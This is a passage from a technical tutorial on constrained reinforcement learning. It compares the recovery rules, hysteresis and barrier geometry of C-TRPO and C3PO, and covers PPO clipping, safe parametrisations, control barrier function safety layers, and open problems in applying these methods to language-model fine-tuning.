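At a margin of zero, the slope $\phi'(u)$ is infinite, and for a negative margin, the barrier's logarithm is undefined. In the C3PO paper, Milosevic and colleagues set the barrier term to infinity in these cases. Every policy, including the current one, is then infinitely far from the current policy, so the trust region is empty.

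Software may compute the substitute divergence without raising an error even when the margins are negative, because the logarithm can be written in terms of the ratio of the new margin to the old one, and the ratio of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose the limit is 25, the current cost is 30 and a proposal lowers it to 27. For $-\log x$ the formula returns 0.32, which looks like an ordinary distance. However, this distance becomes infinite at the limit, so the barrier would keep the agent out of the safe set. For $x\log x$ the formula returns $-1.17$. Added to the KL divergence, this would allow a step whose KL divergence is more than a hundred times the usual radius of 0.01. An implementation therefore has to check the sign of the margin before it computes the distance.

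### The recovery step

When the estimated cost exceeds the limit, C-TRPO drops both the reward and the barrier for that update. It takes the same step as CPO's recovery rule, minimising the cost advantage within a plain KL trust region. The pseudocode of Milosevic and colleagues passes the cost advantage to TRPO with its sign unchanged, but TRPO maximises its objective, so an implementation has to reverse the sign.

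Recovery is ordinary cost minimisation, and the policy is unsafe while it lasts. To collect data for each recovery update, the agent has to run a policy that is over the limit. In the one-state example, with $p$ itself as the parameter and $\delta = 0.01$, an agent that starts at $p = 0.5$ takes full steps to 0.429, 0.359, 0.291 and 0.227. It runs four unsafe policies before the first safe one. Their excess costs add up to 0.58, which is the agent's cost regret so far:

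$$\sum_k \max\{0,\; V_c(\pi_k) - b\}.$$

In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, the agent takes 20,000 steps per update, so four unsafe policies would run for 80,000 steps in total in the environment.

A recovery step always uses the whole radius, however small the violation. From $p = 0.251$, barely over the limit of 0.25, the agent moves back to 0.190 and loses about a quarter of its reward.

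Recovery can also fail. On CarButton, a navigation task for a simulated car with a cost limit of 25, Milosevic and colleagues measured an average cost of 36.8 after training with C-TRPO. Belouadah and colleagues reran C-TRPO on the same task and found an average of 34.8 over the last 100 of 500 updates. C-TRPO switches to recovery at such costs, so it must have spent much of those 100 updates minimising cost without getting below the limit.

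### Resuming reward updates

If C-TRPO resumed maximising reward as soon as the cost fell to the limit, it would have hardly any margin. Milosevic and colleagues report that it can then get stuck at the limit in tasks where the initial policy is unsafe. They don't analyse why, but two properties of the method probably contribute. Near the limit, the barrier slows movement in both directions, so the agent can't gain much reward by moving closer and can't easily move away. The cost estimate is also noisy, so false alarms keep interrupting the reward updates.

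False alarms can be frequent. If each update uses 20 episodes and the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 10, the average cost has a standard error of about 2.2. With a limit of 25, a policy with a true cost of 24 appears to exceed the limit in about a third of updates, and a policy with a true cost of 20 does so in about one in 80.

The remedy is hysteresis, the principle by which a thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. C-TRPO enters recovery when the estimated cost exceeds the limit $b$, but leaves it only when the cost is at or below a lower threshold $b_{\mathrm H}$. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues set this threshold to $0.8\,b$, or 20 for a limit of 25. A short sequence of estimated costs shows the effect:

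| Iteration | Estimated cost | Threshold that applies | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 25 | reward |
| 2 | 24 | 25 | reward |
| 3 | 26 | 25 | recovery |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | recovery |
| 5 | 21 | 20 | recovery |
| 6 | 19 | 20 | reward |
| 7 | 21 | 25 | reward |

A cost of 24 leads to a reward update in iteration 2 but to a recovery update in iteration 4. Only the policy in iteration 3 exceeds the limit, yet the agent ignores reward for three updates. Because the threshold depends on the previous iteration, an implementation also has to choose a threshold for the first policy.

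Hysteresis also slows training. If the implementation measures cost in these units and uses $x\log x$ with $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the barrier lets the predicted cost rise by only about 0.3 per update at a margin of 5. Going from a cost of 20 back to 24 takes at least 17 updates, even if every update moves directly toward the limit.

The gap between the two thresholds is a fraction of the limit, so it shrinks as the limit becomes stricter. The gap is only 0.2 when the limit is 1, which may be less than the noise in the cost estimate, and there is no gap when the limit is zero.

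In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) study a cost limit of zero, which they consider right when any cost means a catastrophe such as a collision. They object that CPO's recovery step lowers the cost without regard for the task and leaves an overly cautious policy. Improving that policy would usually require a temporary rise in cost, which the constraint forbids, so CPO stops improving. C-TRPO would do worse because it could never make a reward update. Costs are never negative in their setting, so under a zero limit no policy has a positive margin and the safe divergence is undefined everywhere. A designer would have to give C-TRPO a small positive limit instead.

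Kanwar and colleagues propose an alternative with no separate recovery phase. It computes the longest permitted step that increases reward and the longest one that reduces cost, then mixes the two so that the update achieves a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. If the two gradients are at right angles and the fraction is one half, the update achieves half the possible cost reduction and half the possible gain in reward. This avoids updates that ignore the task, but intermediate policies may be unsafe, and may stay unsafe for longer than under a rule that only reduces cost.

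### Separating hysteresis from the trust region

Hysteresis could in principle explain all of C-TRPO's advantage over CPO, since an agent that retreats to 80 per cent of the limit after every violation will violate the limit less often under any update rule. Milosevic and colleagues tested this by training both algorithms with and without hysteresis on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds each. They compared averages over the middle half of the runs to reduce the influence of outliers.

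Hysteresis made both CPO and C-TRPO safer. But C-TRPO without hysteresis had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the changed distance must also reduce cost regret. This is the most informative of the ablations because it varies hysteresis and the distance independently and covers both locomotion and navigation.

Hysteresis also slightly reduced C-TRPO's reward. This is consistent with the time lost in each retreat, but it gives little support to the claim that C-TRPO gets stuck without hysteresis. If stalling were common on these tasks, hysteresis should have raised the reward. Stalling may affect only a few tasks, in which case an average over all eight would hide the benefit.

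Their other ablations, including the earlier tests of $\beta$ and of noise in the cost critic, use only AntVelocity, a task in which a four-legged robot has a speed limit. The added noise has a mean of zero, so that experiment tests random error in the critic but not consistent bias. Milosevic and colleagues also varied the threshold for resuming reward updates, and setting it below the cost limit seemed to help. They suggest that a lower threshold moves the policy away from the edge of the safe set and that estimates of the divergence are more reliable there, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

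C-TRPO finished AntVelocity with an average cost of 18.8, below the limit of 25. It finished above the limit on CarButton and two other navigation tasks, and nobody has shown that the same settings are best on those tasks.

### Reading the training curves

Belouadah and colleagues define three measures of how an algorithm handles violations. Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit, counted after the first 30 per cent of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation to the return below the limit. Reward preservation is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it. Their table of recovery times covers six first-order methods but not C-TRPO.

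For C-TRPO, time to safety doesn't capture the full length of a recovery. In the sequence above, it is one epoch, although recovery takes three updates. It therefore helps to record the kind of update made in each iteration, the estimated cost, and the change in cost that the cost advantage predicted. The following table lists warning signs and what to try. Most entries are based on reasoning about the method, because published experiments cover only a few of them.

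| Sign | Likely cause | What to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost oscillates around the limit | Noisy cost estimates | Hysteresis; more data per update; a smaller radius | Experiment for noise and hysteresis, reasoning for the rest |
| Repeated recovery | Resume threshold too close to the limit, or a limit the agent cannot reach | A lower threshold; a separate run that only minimises cost | Reasoning |
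| Cost just below the limit, reward flat | Margin too small for useful steps, or a local optimum | One deeper retreat, then reward updates again | Reasoning; Milosevic and colleagues recommend hysteresis but don't measure its effect on stalling |
| Large unused margin | Barrier too strong, or a limit that does not restrict the reward | A smaller $\beta$; a check of the cost units | Experiment on one task for $\beta$, reasoning for the rest |
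| Cost rises more than predicted, update after update | Biased cost critic | Centred advantages; more critic training; less reliance on the critic | Reasoning |

Oscillation and repeated recovery are easy to miss in published plots, which usually average over several runs. With hysteresis, a single run can follow a sawtooth, climbing slowly to 25 and then falling quickly to 20. Five runs at different points in this cycle average to a nearly flat line between those values, which looks like a stable, safe policy. The oscillation and recovery are visible in the individual runs and their update types.

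If the policy repeatedly needs recovery, the separate run that ignores reward shows whether the limit is realistic. If even that run stays above 25, changing the barrier or the threshold is unlikely to help, and the task needs a different limit, a better policy network or more data.

A flat reward near the limit may mean that the policy is stuck or that it is close to the best safe policy, which often lies there too. If the angle between the reward and cost gradients, measured with the Fisher matrix, is well above zero, the agent can still gain reward by moving along the limit, and training should continue. If the angle is close to zero, the policy is at or near a local optimum, which may still be a poor one. In their paper on C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues argue that policies which reach the limit too early are more likely to end up in poor optima. One way to test for this is to resume training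 from a saved copy of the policy, with a lower resume threshold for one recovery, and check whether the reward then climbs higher than before.

The same two gradients help explain why a run finishes well below its cost limit. On HumanoidVelocity, another locomotion task, C-TRPO finished at a cost of 12.2 in the experiments of Milosevic and colleagues and 15.9 in those of Belouadah and colleagues, both against a limit of 25. If a plain TRPO step from such a policy would raise the cost, the barrier is restricting the agent, and a smaller $\beta$ or a longer run may earn more reward. If the step would leave the cost unchanged or lower it, the agent doesn't need the unused margin to improve its reward.

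A biased cost critic is harder to spot, because every update can pass the line search while the cost drifts over the limit. Comparing each predicted change in cost with the change measured in the next iteration can reveal the bias. Noise makes the differences scatter around zero, while a consistent gap suggests that the critic is biased or that the steps are too large for the cost advantage to remain accurate. Repeating the comparison with a smaller radius distinguishes these two causes, because the error from large steps shrinks faster than the steps themselves.

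The simplest bias is a constant offset. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a GAE parameter of 0.95, the values Belouadah and colleagues used in their experiments, a critic that overestimates the future cost of every state by 10 lowers every cost advantage by about 1.7. Subtracting the average advantage removes this error. It does not help if the critic underestimates the cost of particular states, such as those around a hazard. Actions that lead there then look safer than they are, and the barrier reacts too late. Raising the GAE parameter makes the estimates depend more on recorded costs and less on the critic, but also makes them noisier.

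## A version for proximal policy optimization

Each C-TRPO update requires a linear solve and a line search, as in TRPO. The update is also undefined when the policy is over the limit, so a separate recovery rule has to take over. Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), which Milosevic and colleagues presented as a workshop poster at ICML 2025, avoids both problems. It adds one term to the loss of PPO, which IPO and P3O also build on.

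### PPO's clipped loss

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to get the stability of TRPO from ordinary gradient steps. Write $\rho = \pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$ for the ratio of new to old action probability. PPO maximises the average over the recorded steps of

$$\min\big(\rho\,A_r,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_r\big),$$

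where clip cuts the ratio off at the ends of the range and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the credit stops growing once the ratio reaches 1.2. For an action with a negative advantage, it stops once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. Because of the minimum, changes that make the surrogate worse still count in full.

An agent can optimise this loss in small batches and go through the same data several times, whereas TRPO takes a single step. Unlike TRPO, PPO also works with networks in which the policy and the critic share parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and using no restriction averaged $-0.39$.

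Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not forbid them. In the one-state example, an agent that starts at $p = 0.20$ reaches the clipping limit of 1.2 for the risky action's ratio at $p = 0.24$. The other action's ratio falls to its limit of 0.8 only at $p = 0.36$, so increasing $p$ keeps lowering the loss until then, at a fifth of the original slope. At that point the KL divergence is 0.061, six times TRPO's usual radius. CSPO, the first-order method of Belouadah and colleagues, uses the same clipping but also ends an update early once the measured KL divergence exceeds a threshold.

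### The central path

A fixed barrier of weight $m$, as in IPO, leaves a margin of $m$ in the one-state example no matter how long training lasts. One remedy is to solve the problem repeatedly with smaller and smaller weights. The solutions trace a curve, the central path, which leads to the best safe policy. The continuous version of C-TRPO follows such a path without solving the intermediate problems.

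Let $d_0$ be the occupancy measure of the initial policy and $\Phi_{\mathrm C}$ the safe mirror function. The central path consists of the solutions

$$d_t = \arg\max_d \Big\{ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) - \frac1t\, D_{\Phi_{\mathrm C}}(d\,\|\,d_0) \Big\}.$$

For small $t$ the divergence dominates and keeps the policy near its starting point. As $t$ grows, the barrier's weight $\beta/t$ falls towards zero. At the maximum, the gradient vanishes along every direction that stays within the occupancy polytope, which gives, along those directions,

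$$\nabla\Phi_{\mathrm C}(d_t) = \nabla\Phi_{\mathrm C}(d_0) + t\,r, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \nabla^2\Phi_{\mathrm C}(d_t)\,\frac{\mathrm{d}}{\mathrm{d}t}d_t = r .$$

The second equation describes the natural gradient for $\Phi_{\mathrm C}$ in infinitely small steps, and C-TRPO approximates it when its radius is small. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the correspondence for linear programs in general. The C3PO paper prints a plus before the divergence. This must be a misprint, because with $-\log x$ the divergence is infinite at the cost limit, so a plus would put the maximum there for every $t$.

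In the one-state example, the slope of the reward is 1, so the slope of the mirror function,

$$\Phi_{\mathrm C}'(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \beta\,\phi'(u), \qquad u = 0.25 - p,$$

grows by exactly $t$. From $p = 0.20$ to the limit, the first term changes by less than 0.3, so the barrier has to account for nearly all the growth. For $-\log x$ it contributes $\beta/u$, and the margin shrinks roughly as $\beta/t$. For $x\log x$ it contributes $-\beta\log u$ plus a constant, and the margin shrinks roughly as $e^{-t/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the margins are:

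| Time $t$ | Margin with $-\log x$ | Margin with $x\log x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.0477 | 0.0218 |
| 5 | 0.0401 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.0334 | 0.000003 |
| 100 | 0.0084 | practically 0 |

Müller and Cayci also prove that, in general, the gap to the best policy's reward at time $t$ is at most the divergence between that policy and the initial one, divided by $t$. For $x\log x$, this bound is about $0.057/t$ in the example, far more than the actual gap. For $-\log x$, the divergence is infinite because the best policy is at the limit, so the bound is uninformative even though the gap closes.

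The margin shrinks only as $1/t$ in time $t$, but by a roughly constant fraction per update, because an update covers more time when the margin is smaller. With $-\log x$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a full C-TRPO step covers about 2.85 units of time from a margin of 0.05 and about 28 from a margin of 0.005.

### From a barrier to a cap on cost

Milosevic and colleagues derive C3PO by simplifying C-TRPO's update in several steps. They first give the KL divergence and the barrier separate limits:

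$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{A}_r(\pi') \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm B}(\pi',\pi) \le \delta_{\mathrm B} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

$D_{\mathrm B}$ is the sampled barrier term for $-\log x$. C-TRPO bounds the sum of the KL divergence and $\beta D_{\mathrm B}$ by a single radius $\delta$. If $\delta_{\mathrm{KL}} + \beta\,\delta_{\mathrm B} \le \delta$, every policy that meets the two new conditions also lies in C-TRPO's trust region.

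Since the barrier term depends only on the share of the margin that the proposal uses up, a limit on it is equivalent to a cap on the predicted rise in cost, $\mathbb{A}_c(\pi') \le w\,u$. The share $w$ follows from $\delta_{\mathrm B}$ by the Lambert formula for C-TRPO's sampled update, and conversely

$$\delta_{\mathrm B} = -\log(1-w) - w .$$

The equivalence holds only for proposals that raise the cost. The barrier also restricts proposals that lower it, but the cap doesn't, so C3PO can move away from the limit as fast as the clipping allows.

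Milosevic and colleagues set $w = 0.05$, which corresponds to a barrier radius of about 0.0013. An agent that uses its full allowance keeps 95 per cent of its margin at each update, so the margin halves in about 14 updates. In the one-state example, this agent moves from $p = 0.20$ to 0.2025 and then to 0.2049. It takes 77 updates to get within 0.001 of the limit.

The next step replaces the cap with an exact penalty on exceeding it:

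$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{A}_r(\pi') - \kappa\,\max\big\{0,\; \mathbb{A}_c(\pi') - \min(u,\, w\,u)\big\},$$

still under the KL limit. For a safe policy, the minimum is $w\,u$, the cap. For an unsafe policy, the margin $u$ is negative and the minimum is $u$ itself, so the penalty disappears only if the predicted cost falls by the whole excess. The same formula therefore works on both sides of the limit, and C3PO needs no recovery mode.

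C3PO replaces the KL limit with PPO's clipping, which it also applies to the cost advantage. For the cost, it takes the maximum of the clipped and unclipped values, so changes that raise the predicted cost count in full and only the credit for reducing it is limited. The agent minimises the sum of PPO's loss and the penalty by ordinary gradient steps. Milosevic and colleagues report $\kappa = 30$ and say they vary the coefficient linearly during training. If a schedule starts below the cap's Lagrange multiplier, the reward gained by exceeding the cap can outweigh the penalty early in training.

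The scale mismatch that can disable C-TRPO's barrier also affects the cap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, omitting the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes a nominal $w$ of 0.05 act like 5, so the cap allows a rise of five times the margin.

### A penalty that moves with the policy

With $w = 1$, the penalty is the same as P3O's. Both methods add a kinked penalty to PPO's loss. P3O puts the kink at the cost limit, while C3PO puts it a twentieth of the way from the current policy's cost to the limit and moves it after every update.

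The main argument for C-TRPO was that changing the distance leaves the objective's optimum in place, whereas a fixed barrier shifts it. C3PO's penalty also leaves the optimum in place, which weakens the contrast between geometry and penalties. At the current safe policy, both the penalty and its slope are zero, so the full reward gradient remains and the penalty never makes the agent settle short of the limit. P2BPO, another relative of P3O that Milosevic and colleagues discuss, replaces the kink in P3O's penalty with a smooth curve but leaves the penalty at the limit.

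Moving the kink also makes errors less dangerous. A P3O policy that overshoots the kink exceeds the limit, whereas a C3PO policy would have to rise twenty times as far as permitted to reach the limit. Suppose an agent at $p = 0.24$ estimates its margin as 0.02 when it is actually 0.01. C3PO then lets it move to 0.241, while C-TRPO with $x\log x$ would let it move to about 0.256.

C3PO loses part of C-TRPO's geometry, however. In the earlier example, the policy can move in two directions, the reward gradient is at 45 degrees to the cost gradient, the margin is 0.05 and the KL radius is 0.01. With an exact KL limit in place of clipping, C3PO raises the cost by 0.0025, the most its cap allows. C-TRPO with $-\log x$ raises it by only 0.0004, despite its larger barrier radius, because moving towards the cost limit uses up radius that it could use to move along the limit. C3PO has a separate allowance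 for each kind of movement, so it uses both in full.

The paper proves that the cap and the separate barrier limit lead to the same update when the predicted cost rises. This result does not prove that repeated updates stay near the central path. In effect, C3PO solves CPO's problem with the cut moved closer to the current policy and enforced by a penalty.

After a violation, C3PO no longer differs from P3O. From $p = 0.251$, C-TRPO's recovery step leads back to 0.190, whereas C3PO's objective has its maximum at 0.250. C3PO therefore loses almost no reward but has no margin left. The cap is then zero, and the agent can improve only by moving along the limit or away from it. Because C3PO has no hysteresis to restore a margin, one noisy estimate can end the gradual approach to the limit that the method relies on.

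C3PO has no penalty error in the idealised setting, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a finite penalty discourages violations without forbidding them. Müller therefore overstates its safety in the slides on natural policy gradients, which credit both C-TRPO and C3PO with guaranteed safety and no penalty error. Milosevic and colleagues write in their introduction that C3PO exhibits "strict feasibility during training", but in their experiments section they report that its policies stay within the limit for most training iterations. They leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

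### Early contact with the limit

Milosevic and colleagues argue that staying safe during training can increase the final reward, although researchers usually assume that it reduces reward. Their reason is that a policy that reaches the safety limit too early is more likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum. This cannot happen in the linear program over occupancy measures, where every local optimum is a global optimum. The argument therefore concerns neural networks, which can represent only some policies and whose safe parameters form a non-convex set.

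A made-up case shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy has two parameters $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0, and earns a reward of $x + y$. The cost limit allows $x$ up to 1, except where $y$ is between 1 and 2, where it allows only 0.2. If an agent raises $x$ quickly, it reaches the limit at $x = 1$ and moves along it until $y = 1$. To go further it would first have to lower $x$ by 0.8 and lose reward, so it stays at a reward of 2. An agent that still has $x = 0.1$ when $y$ reaches 1 can keep raising $y$ past 2 and then raise $x$.

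But the opposite case is just as easy to construct. If the limit excluded values of $x$ below 0.5 on that stretch, the quick agent would pass and the slow one would get stuck. Keeping a margin can help or hurt, depending on the task, and the argument includes no reason to expect tasks where it helps to be more common.

The evidence in the paper is also mixed. The main illustration is a schematic drawing, and the caption of a later figure describes its training curves as hand-picked. The full results allow a fairer test:

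- **P3O** is C3PO's closest relative. On RacecarCircle, a driving task, C3PO earned 25.9 and P3O 0.9, both within the limit, which fits the argument. On three of the four locomotion tasks, however, P3O earned more, although on one of them it ended slightly over the limit.
- **CPO** can reach the limit within a few updates, so it should suffer most from early contact. On HalfCheetah, Humanoid and RacecarCircle it earned more than C3PO, and both methods ended within the limit. The spread between random seeds is large enough that these differences may be due to chance.
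- **PPO without any cost limit** is informative on PointPush, where a robot has to push a box to a goal. C3PO earned 4.5 there and every other method at most 1.1. PPO earned 0.9, so the poor optimum on this task exists even when there is no limit to run into.

The comparison with P3O doesn't isolate the effect of $w$, because each method ran with its own recommended settings. A cleaner test would vary only $w$, using values of 0.05, 0.2 and 1. If early contact is harmful, the final reward should fall as $w$ rises, at least on tasks where all runs end within the limit and have time to use up most of their margin.

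### Language models

PPO is a standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models, which Milosevic and colleagues name as a future application of C3PO. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published work using C3PO or C-TRPO for this purpose. Existing work on constrained fine-tuning mostly uses multipliers. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), Safe RLHF uses one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for harm, and PPO maximises the helpfulness score while a multiplier keeps the average harm below a threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, which brings it closest to P3O and C3PO.

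Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO has no critic. It compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of those scores. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and Rowe, 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO and finds that if the algorithm combines reward and costs into one score before dividing, changing one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the reward and all the other costs. C3PO would face a related problem, because it compares the cost advantage with a margin in units of cost. After the division, an advantage of 1 means one standard deviation, whether the answers differ greatly in harm or hardly at all. A version of C3PO for GRPO would therefore need cost advantages that keep their original scale.

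C3PO would also need an accurate harm score. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains vision-language models with a limit on harm and finds that the multiplier's behaviour is determined by bias in an off-the-shelf scorer rather than by the chosen limit. Calibrating the scorer on a few hundred labelled answers, and preserving the multiplier's effect when rewards are divided by their spread, cut harm on held-out prompts to 4.8 per cent, from 8.9 per cent with standard GRPO. The same bias would affect C3PO's margin. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent harmful answers and the scorer always reads two percentage points too low. A model at the limit would seem to have a margin of two points, and C3PO would let the true rate drift towards 7 per cent, however small $w$ is.

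Clipping may be a further weakness. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises PPO for measuring how much a policy changes only by the probability of the sampled token, the word fragment that the model produced. This measure is noisy when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio of new to old probability is 10, far outside the clipping range, although the distribution has barely changed. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio stays just inside the range, although 19 per cent of the total probability has moved to other tokens. C3PO relies on clipping to keep policies close enough for the predicted cost to be accurate, so a large change that clipping misses could also make its cap unreliable.

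## Policies parametrised so that unsafe behaviour cannot be expressed

C-TRPO and C3PO train networks that can represent unsafe policies, and they restrict the updates that would lead to one. The alternative is to choose the parameters so that every setting gives a safe policy. In the one-state example, the agent can set

$$p = 0.25\,\sigma(\theta), \qquad \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

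where $\theta$ is any real number. The sigmoid $\sigma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so $p$ stays strictly below the limit of 0.25 whatever the optimiser does to $\theta$.

### A change of parameters is a change of distance

With $u = 0.25 - p$ for the margin, the slope of this map is $4pu$. A small change $\Delta\theta$ moves $p$ by $\Delta p \approx 4pu\,\Delta\theta$, so the ordinary squared distance in $\theta$ is

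$$(\Delta\theta)^2 \approx \frac{(\Delta p)^2}{(4pu)^2} = \Big(\frac1p + \frac1u\Big)^2 (\Delta p)^2 .$$

Near the limit, $4p$ is close to 1 and the factor is close to $1/u^2$, which is the curvature of the barrier $-\log x$.

| $p$ | Margin | Curvature from $\theta$ | Curvature of KL and $-\log x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 278 | 56 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 625 | 406 |
| 0.24 | 0.01 | 10,850 | 10,005 |
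| 0.249 | 0.001 | 1,008,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose each update may change $\theta$ by at most 0.141, so that $\tfrac12(\Delta\theta)^2 \le 0.01$. One update then moves the agent from $p = 0.20$ to 0.205, and it takes about 29 updates to get within 0.001 of the limit, as many as C-TRPO takes with $-\log x$. Plain gradient steps with a fixed learning rate slow down even more, because the gradient $4pu$ shrinks too. At a learning rate of 1, getting that close takes about a thousand updates.

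The same holds with many parameters. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the policy with respect to $\theta$, a plain gradient step in $\theta$ moves the policy by $JJ^\top$ times the reward gradient. This is a natural gradient step with metric $(JJ^\top)^{-1}$, provided the inverse exists. Choosing a squashing function therefore amounts to choosing a barrier. For instance, $p = 0.25\sin^2\theta$ gives a curvature of about $1/u$ near the limit, as $x\log x$ does. With this function, $p$ reaches its limit of 0.25 exactly at $\theta = \pi/2$ and cannot exceed it for any $\theta$.

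An optimiser that measures distance between policies, such as TRPO, undoes the effect by taking longer steps in $\theta$ where the sigmoid is flatter. Starting from $p = 0.20$, the first two TRPO updates raise $p$ to 0.236 and then 0.2498, and the third raises $\theta$ by more than 300. The computer then rounds $\sigma(\theta)$ to 1 and the gradient to zero, so the agent is safe but can no longer learn.

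The sigmoid also slows the agent when $p$ is near 0. At $p = 0.01$ the curvature is 10,850, the same as at 0.24, whereas the KL divergence has a curvature of only about 101 there. Safe exploration usually starts from a cautious policy, and with this parametrisation the agent is slow to move away from it.

In the two-decision example, the agent goes on with probability $x$ and is then careless with probability $y$, so it fails with probability $xy$, which must not exceed 0.1. A designer could enforce this limit by setting $x = \sigma(\theta_1)$ and $y = \sigma(\theta_2)\min\{1, 0.1/x\}$, which caps the probability of carelessness at 0.2 when the agent goes on half the time. This construction works because the safe set has a known formula, $xy \le 0.1$. A walking robot's expected cost depends on unknown dynamics and on the action probabilities in every state, so the designer has no such formula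 to build in. Practical methods instead constrain something the designer can write down or test.

### Limits on states and limits on expected cost

Several of these methods require every visited state to satisfy a condition, such as a minimum distance from a wall. Given a model that predicts the next state, the agent can check this condition one action at a time.

A limit on expected cost can't be split into separate rules about single actions, because whether a risky action is acceptable depends on how often the policy takes it elsewhere. In the one-state example, such a rule can only forbid the risky action, which gives $p = 0$, or allow it, which permits any $p$ up to 1, so it can't limit the action to at most a quarter of the time.

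A limit on expected cost may guarantee little about any single run. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) defines a cost for simulated robots among obstacles so that, without discounting, the limit caps the probability of a collision at roughly the number of steps times a constant. With 50 steps and a constant of 0.01, about half the runs could collide and the policy would still count as safe. For a second robot the constant is 0.05, which puts the cap above 1, so it excludes nothing. The trained policies may collide far less often than the constraint allows.

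### Correcting each action

The most direct way to enforce a condition on states is to put a layer between the policy and the machine that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Let $z(s)$ be the clearance, a function that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and let the state change as $\dot s = f(s) + G(s)a$. The layer demands

$$\nabla z^\top\big(f + G a\big) + \alpha z \ge 0,$$

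so the clearance may shrink at most at the rate $\alpha z$. A function $z$ for which some action always satisfies this condition is a control barrier function. For a robot moving along a line towards a wall, with $\alpha = 5$, the condition limits its speed to five times its distance from the wall. At a distance of 0.5 it may move at 2.5, at a distance of 0.1 only at 0.5, and at the wall it has to stop.

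Among the actions that meet the condition, the layer picks the one closest to the policy's action $a_\pi$. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the solution for one constraint, which in its simplest form is

$$a = a_\pi - \min\{0, \chi\}\,\frac{G^\top\nabla z}{\lVert G^\top\nabla z\rVert^2}, \qquad \chi = \nabla z^\top(f + G a_\pi) + \alpha z .$$

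The layer acts at every time step, whereas PCPO's projection corrects the whole policy once per update. The layer needs the dynamics $f$ and $G$ and a valid clearance function.

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) proves that its layer keeps the agent in the safe set throughout learning, but only in the limit as the time step goes to zero. If the robot in front of the wall updates its speed every 0.1 seconds, $\alpha = 5$ lets it cover half the remaining distance before the next update. With $\alpha = 15$, it would cover 1.5 times the remaining distance and hit the wall.

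While the layer is active, small changes in the blocked part of $a_\pi$ do not change what the robot does, so differentiating through the layer gives a zero gradient in that direction. Policy gradient methods can avoid this derivative by treating the layer as part of the environment, since they need only the probability of the original action. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety* proves that the gradient estimate is then unbiased. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019) had already combined such layers with methods like TRPO. But the agent cannot learn from reward whether to request a speed of 3 or 30 if the layer turns both into 0.5.

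Chen and colleagues show that a layer can also make a robot stop permanently before it reaches its target, even if the original controller reaches the target from every starting position. For example, if the target is behind a round obstacle, the policy may steer straight at the obstacle, and the robot gets stuck there because the layer cancels its forward motion.

With several constraints, the layer generally has to solve a quadratic program at every time step. Chen and colleagues avoid this by merging the clearances into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest clearance. With their five obstacles and four walls, the function can be up to 0.44 below the smallest clearance, so the layer also excludes some safe states.

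Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, compared a layer of this kind with their own method, ATACOM, on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a figure of eight between walls. ATACOM behaved more safely, with and without disturbances. They attribute this to ATACOM adjusting actions gradually as the quadrotor approaches a wall, whereas the layer's quadratic program changes an action only when it would break the condition.

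### Moving along the constraint

ATACOM stands for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". It introduces a slack variable $\mu$ for each constraint and sets it equal to the clearance $z(s)$, so that $z(s) - \mu = 0$. The pairs of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form a curved surface, the constraint manifold. The slack changes according to $\dot\mu = \alpha(\mu)\,a_\mu$, where $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $a_\mu$ is an artificial control input of limited size. It can therefore shrink no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero in finite time. An agent that moves only along the surface keeps $z(s)$ equal to $\mu$, so its clearance stays positive and it remains safe.

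For the robot in front of the wall, one free number $a$ remains, and the robot's speed is

$$\frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;|a| .$$

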